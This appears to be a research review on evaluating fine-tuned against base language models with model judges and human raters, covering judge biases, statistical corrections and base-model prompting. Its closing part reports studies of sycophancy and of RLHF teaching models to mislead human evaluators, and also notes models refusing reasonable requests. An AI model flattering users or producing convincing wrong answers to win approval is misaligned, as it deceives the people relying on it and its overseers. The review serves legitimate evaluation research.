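On the 5,360 comparisons that involved GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5.2 agreed with 72% of the votes. A program that always picked GPT-4 Turbo would have agreed with 76%, because people chose GPT-4 Turbo that often. The correlation between GPT-5.2's verdicts and the votes was only 0.18. These figures imply that GPT-5.2 gave GPT-4 Turbo a win rate of about 81%, which is only about 5 points too high, even though it was poor at predicting which comparisons GPT-4 Turbo would win.

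Researchers also check whether a judge ranks models in the same order as human voters. In 2024, AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models had a correlation of 0.94 with Chatbot Arena's human ranking, or 0.98 with length control. Liu and colleagues repeated the check on 23 models in 2025 and found correlations of 0.76 and 0.75, compared with 0.91 for Arena-Hard. They think the newer models were harder to rank because those models were stronger. They also used a human ranking adjusted for style, which may account for part of the drop.

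### When the ranking is right and the gap is wrong

A rank correlation depends only on the order of the models, so it can be perfect even if every win rate is wrong. The AlpacaFarm results include a good example. Judges and crowdworkers both compared models with OpenAI's Davinci003, an earlier fine-tuned model:

| Model | Judged win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, a base model | 11.3% | 6.5% |
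| Davinci001 | 24.4% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA 7B after SFT | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% |

The model judges and the human raters ranked these five models in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. But SFT raised LLaMA's win rate by 25.4 points with the model judges and by 37.8 points with the human raters, so the improvement measured by the model judges was about a third smaller.

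The difference is also large in log-odds:

- **Judges:** from −2.06 to −0.55, a gain of 1.52, or about 263 Elo points
- **People:** from −2.67 to −0.23, a gain of 2.44, or about 423 Elo points

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the SFT model would beat the base model 82% of the time according to the language-model judges and 92% of the time according to people. Sampling error can't explain this gap, because the improvements measured by the judges and by people differ by 12.4 points, more than four times the standard error of that difference.

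Random mistakes don't explain the difference either, because they would move the SFT model's win rate toward 50%, and the judges put it further from 50% than people did. The judges must have had somewhat different preferences from people.

The table leaves out a second SFT model, trained on more data, which the judges ranked just above the first and people ranked just below it. Even with that model and the preference-trained models included, the rank correlation between the judges and people was 0.98. Testers need human votes on the same two models to validate a win rate that comes from a language model judge.

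### Order bias

Many judges favour an answer because of where it appears. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced very similar pairs, and showed the judges each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75% of cases.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that position bias persisted in four families of open models. Across 9,312 judgements, swapping the order of the answers reversed the verdict for 55.4% of pairs. The rate ranged from 42.1% for Qwen to 78.8% for Gemma.

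Indecision alone can't make a judge reverse its verdict on more than 50% of pairs when the answers are swapped. If a judge picks one answer with probability p each time, regardless of order, the chance that its two verdicts differ is 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. Gemma's rate was higher, so it must often have chosen by position. A judge that ignored the content and picked the first answer 88% of the time would reverse on 0.88² + 0.12², or about 79%, of pairs.

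Soumik concluded that order bias is now negligible because five recent judges showed almost none on pairs of identical answers. Identical answers are a weak test, because Zheng and colleagues' judges also called them a tie every time but often reversed their verdicts when two slightly different answers swapped places. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o, one of Soumik's five judges, reversed its verdict on 58% of AlpacaEval pairs and 51% of Arena-Hard pairs.

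Judging each pair in both orders prevents this bias from favouring either model, but it doesn't show which answer the judge would have preferred without the bias. If half the verdicts reverse with the order and count as ties, and the fine-tuned model wins 90% of the rest, its win rate is only 70%. Testers should therefore publish the reversal rate along with the win rate.

### A judge's preference for its own text

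Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than people gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. But both judges also favoured some other models, and the researchers had too little data to tell whether either was biased towards itself. A strong model may also choose its own answers because they are better.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to remove this ambiguity by comparing answers of equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded answers from 20 other models to 100 AlpacaEval instructions, and the researchers paired answers whose average grades differed by no more than 0.25 points out of ten. Each model then judged its own answers against others. The researchers measured bias as how often a model picked its own answer in both presentation orders, minus how often it picked a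 preselected answer in both orders when neither answer was its own.

Eight models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured other models' answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured its own most, picking them 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4% (a bias of +0.307). Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured its own least, picking them 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2% (a bias of −0.229).

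Subtracting the baseline doesn't fully remove a judge's general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Either answer in a baseline pair can be the preselected one, so a preference for long answers helps the preselected answer as often as it hurts it, and the baseline mostly reflects how consistent the judge is. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would still appear to favour its own answers. The measure also depends on GPT-5 and Gemini judgments of which answers are equally good.

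Awuni and colleagues compared different judges' support for the same candidate, so the candidates' answers didn't need to be equally good. Judges and candidates came from the same four families, but no model judged its own answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three, a difference of 7.6 points. The difference was positive for every family, ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. A simpler comparison, between a judge's support for its own family and its support for others, made Qwen look very biased and Yi unbiased, mainly because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst.

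Judges may prefer answers from their own model family partly because the text is more familiar. On average, a judge assigned about twice as much probability to each token of an answer from its own family as to a token from another family. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. That doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference, because the same features could make an answer both more predictable and more likely to be preferred.

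Hiding the models' names does little to stop judges from favouring text like their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged selections from a shared list of story requirements, so the selections carried no trace of a model's writing style. Without labels, the models showed no preference for their own selections. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered its score, regardless of which model had made it. Testers should still hide the names, but most of the preference in ordinary comparisons probably comes from the text itself.

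Breaking the judgement into parts helps somewhat. Yang and colleagues had the most biased judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Using judges from several families also helps, provided no family is overrepresented. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of outcomes differed between a balanced panel and one with a judge from the same family as a candidate.

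Both studies compared fine-tuned models. A judge from the same family as the model being tested could exaggerate the gain from fine-tuning, as a related reward model could, because a fine-tuned judge probably writes more like the fine-tuned model than like the base model.

### Ranking models by how well they judge

Liu and colleagues asked whether models that write better answers are also better judges. They ranked 15 fine-tuned models by their win rates with GPT-4o as the judge, and again by how often each model's verdicts matched GPT-4o's. The two rankings correlated at 0.97 on Arena-Hard and 0.84 on AlpacaEval, counting only pairs of answers on which GPT-4o gave the same verdict whichever answer came first. With the other pairs included, the correlations fell to 0.79 and 0.74.

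The AlignEval benchmark builds on this finding. It contains 2,671 pairs of answers to Arena-Hard requests, with verdicts from GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A new model judges the pairs, and its score depends on how well it matches those verdicts, so nobody needs to pay for a judge to read the new model's own answers.

AlignEval's ranking of 23 models had a correlation of 0.86 with Chatbot Arena's when it used GPT-4o's verdicts, and 0.89 when it used Claude's. Combining either version with IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions that a program can check, raised the correlation to 0.95. But IFEval alone reached 0.92, so AlignEval added fairly little. Developers could raise a model's AlignEval score by training it to judge, without improving its answers.

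AlignEval is a poor fit for measuring the gap between a base model and its fine-tuned version. It scores a model on agreement with a judge rather than on win rate, so it can't show how often people would prefer the fine-tuned model. A base model might also score poorly only because it doesn't respond with a verdict.

### Correcting a judge with human votes

Testers can combine a judge's verdicts on many comparisons with human votes on a few. The usual method, prediction-powered inference, uses the votes to estimate the judge's error:

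estimate = H + λ(J_large − J_small)

H is the human win rate in the small sample, J_small is the judge's win rate on the same comparisons, and J_large is its win rate on a separate, larger sample without human votes. The weight λ controls how much the judge's verdicts count. If λ is 0, the estimate uses only human votes. If λ is 1, it equals the judge's win rate on the large sample minus the judge's average error on the small one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate with λ = 1 is unbiased, however inaccurate the judge is. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a suitable λ never makes it noisier than human votes alone.

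Suppose people vote on 200 comparisons and prefer the fine-tuned model in 80% of them. The judge prefers it in 88% of the same comparisons and in 90% of another 2,000. With λ = 1, the estimate is

80% + (90% − 88%) = 82%

The human votes alone have a margin of error of about 5.5 points. Suppose the judge disagreed with people on 24 of the 200 comparisons, favouring the fine-tuned model in 20 of them and the base model in 4. The corrected estimate would then have a margin of about 4.9 points. Giving the judge's votes a weight of about 0.65 minimises the margin, producing an estimate of 81.3% with a margin of 4.6 points.

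With the best weight, n human votes and N additional judged comparisons are worth about

n / (1 − ρ² × N/(n + N))

human votes, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the votes. In the example ρ is about 0.58, so the 200 votes are worth about 290. With Xu and Sun's measured correlation of 0.18, they would be worth only about 206. This correlation must hold across prompts for the models in question. Knowing which model is better overall adds nothing, because the votes already show that. A judge can therefore rank models well and still save very few votes.

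Xu and Sun found that the standard correction improved their estimates only slightly. They got better estimates by training a classifier to predict which comparisons GPT-5.2 and people would agree on, and using GPT-5.2's verdicts only for those. This reduced the average error at every sample size they tried, from 100 to 500 human votes.

The comparisons that people vote on should be a random sample of the ones the tester cares about. Most versions of the method also assume that testers don't use earlier votes to choose the next comparisons. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to tests that use earlier votes to choose pairs of models.

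A correction estimated for one model may be wrong for another. In AlpacaFarm, the judges overstated the base model's win rate against Davinci003 by 4.8 points and understated the SFT model's by 7.6. Applying the base model's correction to the SFT model would have lowered a win rate that was already too low.

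## How prompting and sampling the base model change the gap

A base model's result in these tests depends on elicitation, meaning what text testers put before the request, how they pick each token and when they stop the output. A base model can lose because it can't do a task or because the test didn't prompt it to try. Only the first kind of loss suggests that fine-tuning added an ability. Several experiments since 2023 have tried to distinguish the two.

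### Why a plain base model loses

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that a base model given a bare request tends to repeat the question, make up further questions, add background without answering, or answer in a way that people find incoherent or unhelpful. The model may also answer well and then keep writing, because web pages often continue long after someone has answered a question.

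In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) asked evaluators to rate answers to AlpacaEval's 805 requests as excellent, sufficient or not acceptable. The evaluators rejected 94–99% of the answers from four base models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The guidelines required them to reject repeated statements and unrelated content, so they could reject a correct answer if it ran on into unrelated text.

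The same models did well on tests where presentation mattered less. On six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, where questions have short, checkable answers, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 59.9, while six fine-tuned versions averaged between 54.1 and 57.3. Each of the four base models had a higher average than every version An and colleagues fine-tuned from it. The base models' acceptance rates of 1–6% evidently understate their knowledge by a wide margin.

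### Three rules and a set of answers

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how little it takes to make a base model answer requests. They compared models against Llama-2-7B after SFT on LIMA, a set of 1,030 requests with carefully chosen answers. This was much lighter training than Meta gave its own chat version of the model. Every model always chose its most probable next token, and a judge compared their answers to the AlpacaEval requests, controlling for length. The plain base model won 2.4% of its comparisons with the fine-tuned model.

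The first intervention involved no training. The researchers wrote rules that give each possible next token a score, and combined the scores with the base model's probabilities:

P(token) ∝ P_base(token) × e^score

There were three rules:

- **Stop eventually.** The end marker's score starts at zero and rises by 0.06 with each token written. After 100 tokens it is 6, which multiplies the marker's odds against an unaffected token by about 400.
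- **Change 15 fixed tokens.** Words such as "I" and "should" lose points because base models were using them to begin mistaken refusals. The score for "I" is −5, which divides its odds by about 150. Line breaks, bullet points and exclamation marks gain a little.
- **Avoid repetition.** Every token already in the answer loses 1.5 points, which divides its odds by about 4.5.

With these rules, the base model won 24.4% of comparisons. Dropping the stopping rule cut this to 10.4%, dropping the repetition rule to 14.3%, and dropping the fixed changes to 16.3%. None of the rules takes the request into account, so the relevance of the answers came from the base model. Hewitt and colleagues adjusted the rules on 56 separate requests, so the rules are unlikely to have merely fitted the test.

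The second intervention, response tuning, trains the model on LIMA's answers without the questions. The model is shown what a good answer looks like and where it ends, but not which question it answers. The resulting model won 43.3% of comparisons with the model trained on both questions and answers.

Training on answers alone can work only if the base model already connects requests with suitable answers. To check this, the researchers gave the base model a request and two answers, one written for that request and one for another. It assigned the right answer the higher probability 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the fine-tuned model. The base model would still write neither answer if both were much less likely than another exercise question. Training on answers alone makes answers in general more likely, and because the base model already gives the right answer a higher probability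 than the wrong one, the trained model tends to write a suitable answer.

Tests did not support two simpler explanations. About a tenth of LIMA's answers begin by restating the question, which might have taught the connection indirectly, but rewriting those openings only lowered the win rate of a second base model, OLMo-7B, from 43.7% to 43.3%. The chat format's speaker labels, "user" and "assistant", might also have explained the result, but replacing them with "A" and "B" lowered Llama's win rate only to 41.8%.

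Even training on the wrong kind of answer often helped:

| Version of Llama-2-7B | Win rate against the LIMA version | Elo deficit |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.4% | 644 |
| Trained on chess games | 2.1% | 667 |
| Trained on recipes | 14.6% | 307 |
| Trained on short Python programs | 16.9% | 277 |
| Trained on poems | 22.9% | 211 |
| Trained on mathematics word problems | 23.7% | 203 |
| Base model with three rules | 24.4% | 196 |
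| Trained on LIMA's answers only | 43.3% | 47 |

The model trained on poems answered in ordinary prose when asked how US states got their names. The model trained on mathematics also answered general questions, though it often ended with the hash marks and number that close every solution in its training data. Only the model trained on chess kept to what it had learned, replying to almost every prompt with a chess game.

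The Elo figures are rough because length-controlled win rates are estimates, not vote counts. The largest deficits are also sensitive to small changes in win rate. If the base model's win rate were 3.4% instead of 2.4%, its deficit would be 581 points. Still, the rules removed most of the deficit without giving the model any new knowledge. The 2.4% win rate mainly measures how rarely an unaided base model produces something a judge would recognise as an answer.

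### People's ratings of response tuning

Hewitt and colleagues relied on an automated judge, but An and colleagues also tested response tuning with people. They trained each of their four base models on three datasets, once with the questions and once without, which gave 12 models of each kind. Evaluators rejected 2–18% of answers from models trained without questions and 1–14% from models trained with them. For Llama 3.1 8B trained on the largest dataset, they rejected 2% without questions and 1% with them.

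Training on questions as well as answers helped more when a request had several precise conditions. On a benchmark that checks each condition separately, Llama 3.1 8B met 36% of them as a base model, 69% after training on answers alone and 77% after ordinary SFT on both. One request was for exam questions with semicolon-separated keywords in brackets after each question. The model trained only on answers put the keywords first and separated them with commas. An evaluator deciding whether an answer is acceptable might well accept this one.

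The effect of leaving questions out of the training data also depended on model size. The researchers added 500 refusals of unsafe requests to a sample of 1,000 training answers. After training on answers alone, Gemma-2-9B refused 88% of unsafe test requests, close to the 92% it reached with the questions included. Gemma-2-2B refused 45% without the questions and 90% with them. The smaller base model was apparently much worse at inferring which requests the refusals were for.

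### Three examples in the prompt

A prompt can produce some of the effects of fine-tuning without changing the model. Lin and colleagues wrote one called URIAL, which contains a short description of a helpful assistant and three requests with sample answers. The answers are a list of types of renewable energy, advice to a detective on questioning a suspect lawfully, and a refusal to help torture a friend who stole money. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long and stays the same for every new request.

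GPT-4 graded answers to 800 ordinary requests on several qualities, each from 1 to 5, and ChatGPT graded answers to 200 unsafe requests for safety. Base Mistral-7B prompted with URIAL averaged 4.63, while Mistral's own fine-tuned version averaged 4.44. Base Llama-2-70B with URIAL also scored higher than Meta's RLHF version, 4.74 to 4.67, but base Llama-2-7B with URIAL scored lower than its RLHF version, 4.33 to 4.47.

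The style of the examples had a large effect. Llama-2-7B scored 3.05 for helpfulness with only a template that marked where the answer should go, and 3.32 with ordinary worked examples. URIAL's examples, which open warmly, set out their points in a numbered list and close in a friendly way, raised the score to 4.22.

The questions in the prompt matter less than the answers, just as in response tuning. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) varied the questions and answers in URIAL's examples and measured the effect on MT-Bench, which grades responses from 1 to 10. With the answers but no questions, base Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.94 on the first request of each conversation, almost the same as with the full examples (6.99). With the questions but no answers, it scored 5.90, worse than with no examples. Pairing each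 question with an answer to a different kind of task lowered the score to 4.13.

### Sampling settings

Part of URIAL's success came from how Lin and colleagues sampled the answers. They set the temperature to 0, so the model always chose the most probable token. At a temperature of 1, it would draw each token at random in proportion to its probability. They also used a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, much like the third rule in the Llama-2 experiment.

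With these settings and no examples, base Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first requests. URIAL raised this only to 7.00, while Mistral's official fine-tuned version scored 8.06. When Zhao and colleagues varied the settings, the plain base model's score changed a lot, especially with temperature. With URIAL, the score was steady except at a temperature of 1 with no cutoff on unlikely tokens. The fine-tuned model scored about the same at every setting.

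Random sampling can do a lot of damage because even rare bad choices add up over a long answer. If each token has a 1% chance of being a bad choice from the unlikely end of the distribution, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing at least one. Once a base model has written something odd, it tends to continue in the same vein, since odd text is usually followed by more odd text. Fine-tuning seems to make bad choices rarer or easier to recover from.

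Using the same settings for both models is therefore not entirely fair. These results strengthen the suspicion that Anthropic's 2022 study of RLHF measured a larger gain because it removed the cutoff on unlikely tokens for every model.

Good sampling wasn't enough on every test. With the same settings and no examples, base Mistral-7B-v0.2 won only 2.9% of length-controlled comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval. One worked example raised this to 12.0%, and ten raised it to 14.9%, cutting the Elo deficit from about 609 points with no examples to 303. More than ten brought no clear gain. The plain base model scores much closer to its prompted version on MT-Bench than on AlpacaEval, perhaps because an answer that gets a respectable grade by itself can still lose almost every time to a much better one.

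### Follow-up questions

URIAL did much worse on the second request in each MT-Bench conversation:

| Model | Base with URIAL, first request | Base with URIAL, second | Fine-tuned, first request | Fine-tuned, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 5.31 | 8.27 | 7.73 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 5.55 | 8.06 | 7.21 |
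| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

The GPT-4 row is rare evidence about a leading model of its time, because OpenAI gave the researchers access to the base version. With URIAL, the base model averaged 6.50, against 8.99 for the fine-tuned GPT-4 of March 2023. It scored 1.00 lower on first requests and 3.99 lower on follow-ups, so follow-ups account for 80% of the gap.

All three of URIAL's examples end after one answer, which is a likely reason for the low scores on second requests. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples with a follow-up question and answer, Llama-3.1-8B's second-request score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. When they instead kept URIAL's examples unchanged and added three new two-part examples under a separate heading, the score rose to 6.71, which is 58% of the way from 5.31 to the fine-tuned model's 7.73. They didn't report the same fix for GPT-4, so these figures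 don't show how much of its 3.99-point deficit a better prompt would have removed.

Llama-3-70B also scored lower on follow-ups than the older Llama-2-70B, 5.09 against 6.61. The newer base model is unlikely to be that much worse at continuing a conversation. URIAL may suit the older models better, since Lin and colleagues developed it on them.

Training on single exchanges carried over to longer conversations better than prompting with them did. Zhao and colleagues gave Mistral-7B-v0.2 the same examples either in the prompt or as SFT data. With up to 50 examples, the two methods scored almost the same on first requests. On second requests, more examples helped the SFT model but hurt the prompted one, which eventually did worse than the base model with no examples.

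### Prompts chosen to please a judge

A tester who tries many prompts and keeps the best can overstate how well the base model performs in general. Zhao and colleagues searched 100 candidate examples for the ones that most improved MT-Bench scores when added to URIAL. Adding three examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on first requests from 6.95 to 7.81, nearly two-thirds of the way to the fine-tuned version's 8.27. But they chose the examples using the same questions on which they reported these scores. On AlpacaEval, which they did not use in the search, the win rate rose only from 7.3% to 8.2%.

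In *RIDE*, Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem on their main benchmark by using 50 requests left out of the test to choose examples. They first looked for examples that raised GPT-4o's grades, then had GPT-4o rewrite them to be longer, sound more human and include an introduction, numbered steps and a summary. For 20 informative examples, the rewriting increased the average gain per example from 0.18 to 1.02 points across six grades. This is a large effect for a change of presentation with the same questions, though the longer answers may also have contained more information.

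According to Hua and colleagues, base Mistral-7B-v0.1 with their RIDE prompts outperforms its fine-tuned version on all three benchmarks they used. Their results support this on two. On the third, MT-Bench, the fine-tuned model scored 6.59, and the base model scored 6.74, 6.52 and 6.43 with the three RIDE prompts, so it was ahead with only one of them.

The comparison also relies entirely on a model judge and doesn't control for length. On the main benchmark, the prompt made only of informative examples produced answers of about 305 words, compared with 215 for URIAL. The size of the lead also depends on which model grades the answers. Base Mistral with URIAL scored 0.19 points above the fine-tuned version when Lin and colleagues graded mostly with GPT-4, and 0.47 points above it when Hua and colleagues used GPT-4o on nearly the same requests. Human votes on the same pairs would show whether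 people rate this style as highly as GPT-4o does.

### Does fine-tuning mainly change style?

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which format to use with people. LIMA proposed the hypothesis in 2023 and reported good results from fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model on only about 1,000 examples.

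Lin and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B directly, token by token. They had the chat model write an answer, then gave the base model the text before each token and checked what it would have written next. The base model's first choice matched the chat model's token 77.7% of the time, and the chat model's token was among the base model's top three choices 92.2% of the time. The largest differences were mostly in words like "Hello", "However" and "Remember", along with warnings and refusals. Differences were also concentrated near the start of an answer.

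These percentages make the two models seem more alike than their answers are. In a 200-token answer, 77.7% agreement leaves about 45 places where the base model would have chosen a different token. The test also gave the base model the chat model's preceding text at each place, so the base model's own earlier choices never affected its later ones. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to chess, where a weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, yet it could be very hard to work out which of the other moves to change. Their three rules partly address that objection by showing that some very simple changes are enough to produce reasonable answers.

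The evidence for the hypothesis is strongest for light fine-tuning. Base models already rank suitable answers above unsuitable ones, score at least as well as lightly tuned models on knowledge benchmarks, and respond acceptably to most requests after training that includes no requests. However, "style" is a slightly misleading word for what they gain, because it has to include answering the question at all and stopping afterwards, which are most of what makes a response useful.

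Heavier fine-tuning is a different matter. On MT-Bench, the pattern of deficits across categories varies by model:

| Category | Llama-3-70B: base with URIAL | Fine-tuned | GPT-4: base with URIAL | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.80 | 7.35 | 5.98 | 6.80 |
| Coding | 4.35 | 7.85 | 5.55 | 8.55 |
| Writing | 8.10 | 9.80 | 6.10 | 9.65 |
| Humanities | 8.00 | 10.00 | 5.93 | 9.95 |

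For Llama-3-70B, the deficit is about twice as large in mathematics and coding as in writing and humanities. A friendlier format is unlikely to explain that, so Meta's fine-tuning probably made the model more reliable at solving such problems. For GPT-4, the pattern is nearly reversed. Of these four categories, its deficit is smallest in mathematics and largest in humanities. Base GPT-4 is unlikely to handle mathematics but know little history, so its low humanities score looks much more like a failure of the prompt than a lack of knowledge. Each score averages only 20 grades, so small differences between categories mean little.

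Lin and colleagues themselves expected that coding, mathematics and agent tasks might still need training. The experiments with LIMA-sized datasets can't show whether today's much heavier fine-tuning, which includes reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, changes only style.

Prompting cannot prove that a base model lacks an ability, since the tester may not have found the right prompt. The best prompted result is therefore only a lower limit on what the base model can do.

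### What counts as a base model

All this assumes that the base model has never trained on requests and answers. That was only ever roughly true, since ordinary web data includes question-and-answer sites such as Stack Exchange. Hewitt and colleagues note that by 2024, developers were also commonly adding instruction data to pretraining on purpose. Meta hadn't published what went into Llama 2, so the researchers repeated the main experiments on OLMo-7B, whose developers hadn't intentionally included such data. Its win rate was 4.7% as a base model and 43.7% after response tuning, close to the results for Llama.

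An and colleagues also checked their findings on OLMo, and they argue that their other base models can't have seen much text in the chat format they used, because those models failed so badly with it. Their argument is reasonable for that exact format, but a model could have trained on many instructions laid out differently and still fail with unfamiliar markers.

The label has become less informative since then, because developers can also put instruction-like data into midtraining, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. Still, at least one recent base model, which Barolo tried in 2026, didn't behave like an assistant.

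Moving instruction data to an earlier training stage can shrink the measured gap without changing the finished model. Suppose a finished model beats its base version 95% of the time, a lead of 512 Elo points. If the developer moves some of the instruction data into midtraining and calls the result the base model, the same finished model might beat it only 75% of the time, a lead of 191 points. Fine-tuning would appear to add 321 fewer points, but only because midtraining now adds them. Someone comparing gaps from 2022 and 2026 could easily mistake this change for progress in pretraining or a decline in the value of fine-tuning.

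Testers who can't see a base model's training data can look for signs of what it contained. If the model answers a bare request placed between the developer's own chat markers and then stops, its training data very probably included that format.

### Baselines for a fair comparison

No single baseline is right for every purpose. Someone choosing which model to type requests into should care about the plain base model, failures included. Someone asking what fine-tuning added to a model's abilities needs the best answers that the base model can give. A set of baselines serves both:

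| Baseline | What the fine-tuned model's lead over it includes |
|---|---|
| Plain request, ordinary sampling | Recognising a request, stopping, steady sampling, style and ability |
| Plain request, best sampling settings and a stopping rule | Recognising a request, style and ability |
| Worked examples, some with follow-ups | Whatever a short prompt failed to draw out |
| The base model after SFT on about 1,000 general examples | The effect of heavier fine-tuning |

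Few published tests include more than two of these. Askell and colleagues left out unprompted models, for example, so their results can't show how much the prompt contributed.

A fixed rule should decide where the base model's answer ends, because a tester who trims answers by hand could improve them. URIAL puts every request under the same heading, so a tester can cut the output where the model writes that heading again.

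Each model should also get a prompt and settings that suit it, chosen with similar effort on requests outside the test. Using the same prompt for both can lower the fine-tuned model's score. When Zhao and colleagues added the URIAL prompt to Mistral's fine-tuned model, its score fell from 7.92 to 7.58 on first requests and from 7.18 to 6.48 on second requests.

Finally, testers should publish how often each model failed to give an answer, and report first requests separately from follow-ups. The GPT-4 base model was one point behind on first requests and four points behind on the follow-ups that its prompt had never demonstrated. Readers who saw only its average deficit of 2.49 points could conclude that it was moderately worse at everything.

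## What raters reward besides helpfulness

Even against a well-prompted base model, a win rate measures helpfulness only as well as raters can judge it. Some researchers have tested this by changing one feature of an answer, such as how confident it sounds, and seeing how people's ratings change. Others have looked for the effects of the same features in large collections of votes.

### Confident answers hide errors

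Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, first examined which faults lower overall ratings. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four fine-tuned models. One group of crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A second group marked which of ten kinds of error it contained. Six kinds affected the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest effect, and factual errors had a much smaller one. Since crowdworkers also marked the errors, this could mean that raters didn't care much about factual errors or that crowdworkers often missed them.

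A second experiment showed that they missed many. Hidden instructions told the models to write cautiously or assertively, or in simple or complex language. Crowdworkers again marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of about 300 answers themselves. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
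|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers thought the assertive answers were the most accurate of the first three styles, while the researchers found the most errors in them. The researchers' figures are rough because they cover only about 60 answers per style, and people marking their own experiment aren't neutral. But the difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for either problem to explain. Complex language had little effect on how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

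Overall quality ratings correlated with how assertive (0.68) and how complex (0.53) an answer seemed. These correlations don't show that raters reward tone for its own sake, because the confident tone of a good answer may be justified. Instructing models to be cautious also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and refusals usually deserve a low rating.

### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked at whether Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers had favoured flattering replies. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies using 23 features, then fitted a model to predict the preferred reply from those features. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors, although raters also favoured truthful replies.

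The effect was fairly small, with any one feature changing a reply's chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points. A rise from 50% to 56% equals 42 Elo points. If InstructGPT had an advantage of that size over GPT-3 on every prompt, removing it would lower InstructGPT's win rate only from 85% to about 82%. A bias like this can't explain most of the gap between a fine-tuned model and a weak base model, but it could easily determine which of two good fine-tuned models wins.

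Agreement can also be the right response. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid as well as how strongly each answer endorsed it. They applied this to three collections of human choices. HH-RLHF is the data from Bai and colleagues' study, and Community Alignment comes from raters in five countries. The last two columns give the share of comparisons that the more agreeable answer won minus the share it lost:

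| Collection | More agreeable answer won | Less agreeable answer won | Difference on valid factual claims | Difference on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In the remaining comparisons, both answers agreed with the user equally. Much of the preference for agreement in HH-RLHF seems harmless, since it was stronger when the user was right about the facts than when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. The preference in Chatbot Arena is more worrying, because voters favoured agreement most strongly on invalid moral claims, where a helpful answer would usually have disagreed.

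### Wrong answers that convince

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether people can tell a good correction from a persuasive falsehood. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, then showed crowdworkers without internet access two answers, one that corrected the user and explained why, and one that agreed convincingly. The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. They didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so the wrong answers could persuade them but not flatter them. The test was unusually hard because Sharma and colleagues used a reward model to pick each wrong answer from 4,096 attempts.

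If RLHF rewards whatever raters approve of, it might train models to write wrong answers that look correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having people evaluate answers from SFT models and from the same models after RLHF. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. In the other, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run tests on it.

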